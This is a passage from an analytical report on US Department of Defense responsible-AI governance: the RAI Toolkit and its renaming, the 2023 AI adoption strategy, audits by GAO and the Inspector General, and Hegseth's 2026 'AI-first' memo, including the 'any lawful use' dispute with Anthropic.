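The Air Force respondent complained that vendors' proprietary models lacked transparency, a problem that affects several steps of the assessment. Without details of the training data, a team can't tell whether a company undersampled the rare aircraft. The team could still find the 82 per cent figure by testing the finished model on its own records, but would struggle to explain or improve it. The questions about audit access would help a team that had not yet signed a contract, but they are of little use to one that already has a closed model, because the Toolkit gives it no power to demand more from the vendor.

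The press and lawyers covered the Toolkit politely but uncritically. Nextgov quoted Craig Martell, then head of the CDAO, as saying the release "demonstrates our commitment to ethics", and the law firm Akin Gump summarised the six steps. Neither tried the method on a project. The replies to GAO are therefore more informative about how it might work in practice, although they are about responsible AI tools and vendors' models in general.

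### The generative AI toolkit and the change of name

The CDAO launched a second toolkit, for generative AI, in December 2024. It puts into practice a departmental memo, the Guidelines and Guardrails for Governance of Generative AI, which advised components on dealing with the technology's risks early. According to the CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024), the new toolkit kept the structure and much of the content of the first. It added 33 tools, new or modified questions, and a screening guide that helps teams decide whether generative AI suits their task. The guide is a sensible addition, since a team that wants to predict part failures from sensor readings, for example, may well be better off with a conventional model.

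The launch date also weakens the CDAO's claim that work on this toolkit was one reason the Working Council did not meet, since the council still did not meet for about eight months after the launch. Updates to the toolkit may have taken up some of that time.

In February 2026 the first toolkit was still online under its original name. By August the CDAO was calling it the AI Assurance Toolkit, "assurance" meaning evidence that a system works as intended. The new description still referred to the ethical principles, but the toolkit was now described as helping with "potential risks" rather than "potential risks and ethical considerations".

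A later version of the CDAO's *RAI Toolkit* questionnaire shows a similar shift. For ranking risks, it refers teams to the Joint Risk Analysis Methodology, a general military manual, instead of DAGR. It also omits a suggestion to set up a procedure for ethical trade-offs, and a mention of "moral injuries", the lasting distress of people who feel they have done or allowed something wrong. Other changes make the assessment stricter, such as requiring teams to document their risk assessment and describe their discussions with the official who authorises deployment. The parts model would go through much the same checks in either version, but a team working on a weapon would get less prompting to consider how using it might affect the operators.

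It is less clear what happened to the generative AI toolkit. The CDAO had planned to merge it into the main web application, and its August 2026 description of the renamed toolkit does not mention a separate generative version. The CDAO also scheduled GameChanger, the database where teams were supposed to look up relevant policies during the first SHIELD step, to close on 26 June 2026 and moved policy searches to GenAI.mil.

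## AI adoption: the 2023 strategy and the change of course in 2026

The Toolkit helps a project team check one system. In the same month, the Department of Defense published its plan for getting AI into use throughout the military, the *Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy* (2023). In her foreword, Hicks described the task as the "diffusion of these technologies across the enterprise", meaning the whole department.

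The department described adoption as a cycle, though the strategy does not define the term in one line. Developers give users an early version, users and testers report what works, and developers release a better one, ideally within "hours or days, not months or years". For example, analysts using the software that flags vehicles in drone images would get a basic version early, report the trucks it missed and soon receive an update. Buying a licence that nobody uses would therefore not count as adoption.

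### Decision advantage and the AI Hierarchy of Needs

The purpose of adoption is "decision advantage", which roughly means making better decisions faster than an opponent. The department characterised it by five outcomes:

- Battlespace awareness and understanding: knowing where forces are and what they are doing.
- Adaptive force planning and application: changing plans and redirecting forces as conditions change.
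- Fast, precise and resilient kill chains: a kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it.
- Resilient sustainment support: keeping supplies and repairs going despite disruption.
- Efficient enterprise business operations: running the department's offices well.

The department included office work on the list because it argued that success in combat depends on hundreds or thousands of decisions made far from the front. That is plausible, but a goal this broad is easy to meet, since almost any useful software would serve one of the five outcomes. The department also set no target figures for the outcomes and left the measures to later guidance.

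The 2023 strategy arranged the work in a pyramid called the AI Hierarchy of Needs. Good data form the base. The middle layer is analytics, the measures and charts that help leaders understand their field, and the top layer is responsible AI, in the Pathway's sense. For the drone software, the base would be accurately labelled images, and the middle layer might be a chart of how many vehicles analysts find in each region. A team would train a model only after completing those two layers. Because the top layer is "Responsible AI" rather than just "AI", a team that ignored the ethical principles would not, on paper, have reached it.

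Six goals support the pyramid: better data, useful tools for offices and combat units, sound governance with fewer policy barriers, shared infrastructure, partnerships with industry and allies, and more staff with digital skills. Like the Pathway, the governance goal combines responsible behaviour with faster adoption.

The department set an order of preference for obtaining software, "adopt-buy-create". A programme manager who needed vehicle recognition would first look for a tool that another part of the military already sponsored (a narrower sense of "adopt" than in "AI adoption"). If there was none, the manager would buy one, while avoiding dependence on a single supplier and keeping suitable rights to the data. The department would build its own software only for military needs that no existing product met, such as software embedded in custom hardware. This order saves scarce engineers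 for work that companies can't do, but it also makes the department more reliant on vendors and their closed models.

### Decentralised execution

In 2018 the department emphasised central infrastructure for building AI. By 2023, it said, companies offered enough tools for its components to do much more of the work themselves. Each component had 60 days to name an office responsible for the strategy, but could organise itself as it liked and adapt the plan to the state of its data. The people who knew each kind of data would manage it, instead of one central team.

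The department made an exception for some AI development platforms, which it still wanted to centralise because few people knew how to customise AI systems safely. According to GAO, however, the department had merged key parts of the JAIC's own shared platform, the Joint Common Foundation, into Advana by January 2023, and the CDAO later confirmed that it had ended support for the platform in favour of alternatives.

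Decentralisation suits an organisation that both operates submarines and processes payrolls, but it works only if someone at the centre can see what the components are doing and help them learn from one another. The Responsible AI Working Council should have helped with this, but it later stopped meeting for months.

### Can continuous deployment manage risk?

The department accepted that wider use of AI would create technical weaknesses. It wrote that it would manage them "not by flawless forecasting, but by continuous deployment powered by campaigns of learning", and that each release would "incrementally reduce risk".

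Nobody can forecast flawlessly, so this contrast understates the case for the real alternative, which is careful testing before release. The department kept that too, reserving wide use for capabilities that had passed "rigorous testing". Its claim is more convincing as a point about what tests miss, since users find faults that testers never thought of. If those faults are frequent, visible and easy to correct, quick updates are a good way to deal with them. For example, a supply officer who sees an absurd figure on a chart will complain and get a corrected version.

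Rare faults are harder to learn from. Suppose a team wants to be 95 per cent confident that the drone software makes a dangerous error in at most one image in 10,000. Analysts would have to check about 30,000 images without finding such an error, because 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. At 100 images a day, that would take 300 days. A team that released a new version every week would have replaced the software more than 40 times by then. Evidence about an old version applies only partly to a new one, because updates can introduce faults as well as remove them.

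Learning from use also requires someone to look for mistakes, and some components in GAO's survey did not know whether anyone would. And a later software release cannot undo a strike on the wrong vehicle. Continuous deployment is therefore a reasonable way to improve office software, but for weapons it can only supplement advance testing.

### Two auditors and one implementation plan

GAO found in March 2022 that the department's nine AI strategies and plans did not fully describe the resources they needed or the risks of adoption. After the 2023 strategy came out, GAO closed its recommendation for fuller strategies as implemented because the strategy covered data, governance, performance and monitoring, the four parts of GAO's accountability framework. GAO assessed the contents of the strategy and its guidance rather than the results. It was also fairly lenient about resources, since the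 strategy has no budget and leaves the department's components to find suitable "resourcing schemes".

The DoD Inspector General, the department's internal watchdog, was harsher. Its *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office’s … Governance and Acquisition Process* (2024) reported that the strategy's implementation plan and the CDAO's charter were both overdue and still drafts in June 2024. Hicks had wanted the charter by June 2022. Without it, the CDAO and the Chief Information Officer disagreed about what counted as "digital infrastructure", and so about who was responsible for it. More than 60 official documents still formally belonged to the four organisations that had merged into the CDAO, and the new draft policies would absorb or cancel only six of them.

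GAO, however, says that the CDAO shared implementation guidance in March 2024. The inspector general found that the guidance was still a draft three months later. The CDAO's reply to the inspector general largely explains the difference. The office said it had emailed the guidance to data leaders across the department and was already following it. It argued that the guidance needed no formal signature because Hicks had approved the strategy itself. The reply dates the email to 12 March 2023, before the strategy existed, so the year is presumably an error for 2024. A working group with members from 44 organisations also met twice in spring 2024 to plan how to measure progress.

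The two auditors were therefore probably describing the same document at different stages. GAO counted guidance already in circulation, while the DoD Inspector General waited for an approved version. The CDAO supplied one later in 2024, and the inspector general closed that recommendation.

The confusion over roles lasted longer. The charter was issued in November 2024, but the companion document that should define the components' roles in collaborating on AI was not. In August 2026 officials told GAO that they expected to finish that document and an updated charter by April 2027. The recommendation to define these roles is the only one of the seven GAO made in 2022 that is still open.

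### The January 2026 strategy and the case for speed

In a memo of 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, replaced the 2023 strategy's gradual learning with deadlines and called for an "AI-first" force (Department of War, 2026). The memo set a target of getting the newest commercial models to the troops within 30 days of public release, and made a vendor's ability to meet it a primary criterion in buying models. Seven "pace-setting projects" had six months to give a first demonstration. They include GenAI.mil and Swarm Forge, which pairs combat units with technologists to try new ways of fighting. Any office that refused the CDAO's request for data had seven days to justify the refusal.

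Hegseth also told the research and engineering chief to set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that could waive requirements not set by statute. The Pathway and Directive 3000.09's reviews of autonomous weapons are department policy, so on a literal reading the board could waive their requirements. Hegseth listed testing and certification among the "blockers", along with contracting and hiring, although the Pathway had presented testing as a way to speed up adoption.

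Hegseth judged that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define "alignment". In AI research, the word usually means that a system does what its designers or users intend, but he might also have meant agreement between offices.

There is a good case for Hegseth's approach. Rivals are adopting the same technology, and troops can die because a useful tool arrives a year late, though those deaths are harder to trace than deaths from a faulty tool. Newer models are often more reliable than the ones they replace, so slow approval can leave troops with the worse version. Some barriers are little more than duplicated paperwork. For example, Hegseth wanted offices to accept one another's security approvals more quickly, which need not make any system less safe.

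Two critics at the department's own university, Annett and Giordano (2026), agree in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that AI can make operations faster and more effective. But they argue that pressure to adopt it quickly can reduce an organisation's patience for deep evaluation, and that before anyone has settled how to hold people accountable, commanders may come to choose among options that AI has already filtered. They want doctrine to specify where AI may inform or speed up decisions, and to keep responsibility with the commander. They base their warning on incentives and give no examples of systems that failed because of haste.

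Hegseth did not estimate either risk, and the memo's weakness is that it draws one conclusion for all systems and situations, although the balance between the two risks varies. A delay is worthwhile if the harm it is likely to prevent exceeds the benefit it postpones. A month of extra testing is probably too much for a tool that summarises meetings. For target recognition in peacetime, the same month might do little harm and prevent a fatal mistake, but that could change during a war.

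The 2026 strategy differed from its 2023 predecessor less on adoption than on safeguards. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) pointed out that the 2023 strategy had also promoted the rapid use of commercial AI, though with less specific plans. At least one large system spread quickly in 2026. Vincent reports that use of and investment in the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for command and intelligence, surged largely because the department's leaders had ordered that it become a formal, lasting programme.

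### Responsible AI redefined

In a short section of the memo headed "Clarifying 'Responsible AI'", Hegseth rejected models with "ideological 'tuning'" that interferes with truthful answers, and gave the CDAO 90 days to set benchmarks for "model objectivity". He also wanted models without usage limits that could restrict lawful military work, so he required AI contracts to include "any lawful use" language within 180 days, by 8 July 2026.

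Three days after the memo, in a speech at SpaceX, he defined responsible AI as "objectively truthful AI capabilities, employed securely and within the laws" that govern the department, according to Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Truthfulness, security and legality all matter, but this definition leaves out much of the older one, including records that an investigator could audit and a way for operators to switch a system off. Answering prompts truthfully is also mainly a standard for chatbots, and has little bearing on software that steers a drone.

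Objectivity is also hard to measure, because someone must decide which answers are true. In the same speech, Hegseth announced that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, would join GenAI.mil. Defense One described Grok as known for its partisan slant.

Hegseth also said in the speech, "Gone are the days of equitable AI", and linked the term to diversity programmes and social justice. In the 2020 principles, "equitable" concerns unintended bias, which may have nothing to do with social policy. For example, a recognition model might find 96 per cent of tanks but only 60 per cent of mobile missile launchers because its developers had few pictures of launchers. Under the 2020 principle, this is an unintended bias that the developers must look for and reduce.

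Hegseth's rejection of ideological AI would not stop the developers from adding more launcher pictures, which would make the model's output more accurate without making it ideological. That fits his demand for truthful AI. But his definition doesn't require them to measure accuracy separately for each vehicle type, so a model free of ideology could still miss four launchers in ten. A team might even drop such checks if it thought the word "equitable" in its guidance had fallen out of favour. Hegseth's definition and the 2020 principle are more likely to conflict in personnel software. If a model ranked equally qualified women below men, the 2020 principle would require a correction that some officials might now regard as a diversity measure.

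### "Any lawful use" and the dispute with Anthropic

The argument for "any lawful use" is that elected leaders and the law, rather than a software company, should decide what the military may do. A company's limit could also block a lawful operation at a critical moment. One objection is that the law is only a minimum, which is why the department adopted ethical principles in 2020 to supplement it. Another is that companies may know better than their customers where a model is unreliable. In its guide for contractors, *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, the law firm Holland & Knight warned of tension between "any lawful use" and common commercial safety limits, and suggested that some companies might need separate products for the military.

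This tension led to a lawsuit over Anthropic's AI model Claude, which the company prohibited from being used for lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 Hegseth demanded that Anthropic accept all lawful uses. It refused, and in March he declared the use of Claude in the department's systems a supply chain risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic said AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, while Hegseth argued that the company's restrictions could compromise operations. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down a parallel designation, made under another law, as unlawful retaliation for the company's views, but on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the supply chain decision by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds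 Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that the judges had stretched a law aimed at hostile foreign actors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case.

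### Which documents remain in force

Hegseth did not rescind any earlier AI document by name, whereas the 2023 strategy had explicitly superseded its predecessors. Defense One warned that the omission could cause confusion, because the department's earlier preference for "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons remained in effect alongside a contract rule that requires only that a use be lawful.

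The ethical principles and the Pathway appear to remain in force. The CDAO's charter requires it to apply the principles, and the office was still tracking the Pathway's tasks in April 2026. In October GAO still described responsible AI as the approach that implements the principles. The department also agreed to give the Pathway's Working Council a charter, which suggests it has not abandoned the plan.

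The 2023 strategy is in a weaker position. There is no sign that the department formally withdrew it, but the January memo covers many of the same subjects, and officials would presumably follow the Secretary's later orders where the two conflict. Even documents in force may have limited effect. Officials acknowledge that the department's AI weapons and projects don't always closely follow its guidelines, according to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026).

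Hegseth had also ordered the CDAO to make all existing AI guidance consistent with his memo, but he set no deadline and did not say which documents had to change. The Toolkit's new name and revised questions may be part of the CDAO's response, or may only reflect the new vocabulary. Project teams now have two official meanings of "responsible AI" and no public guidance on how to reconcile them. The revised charter and the document on roles, both due by April 2027, would be natural places to provide that guidance.
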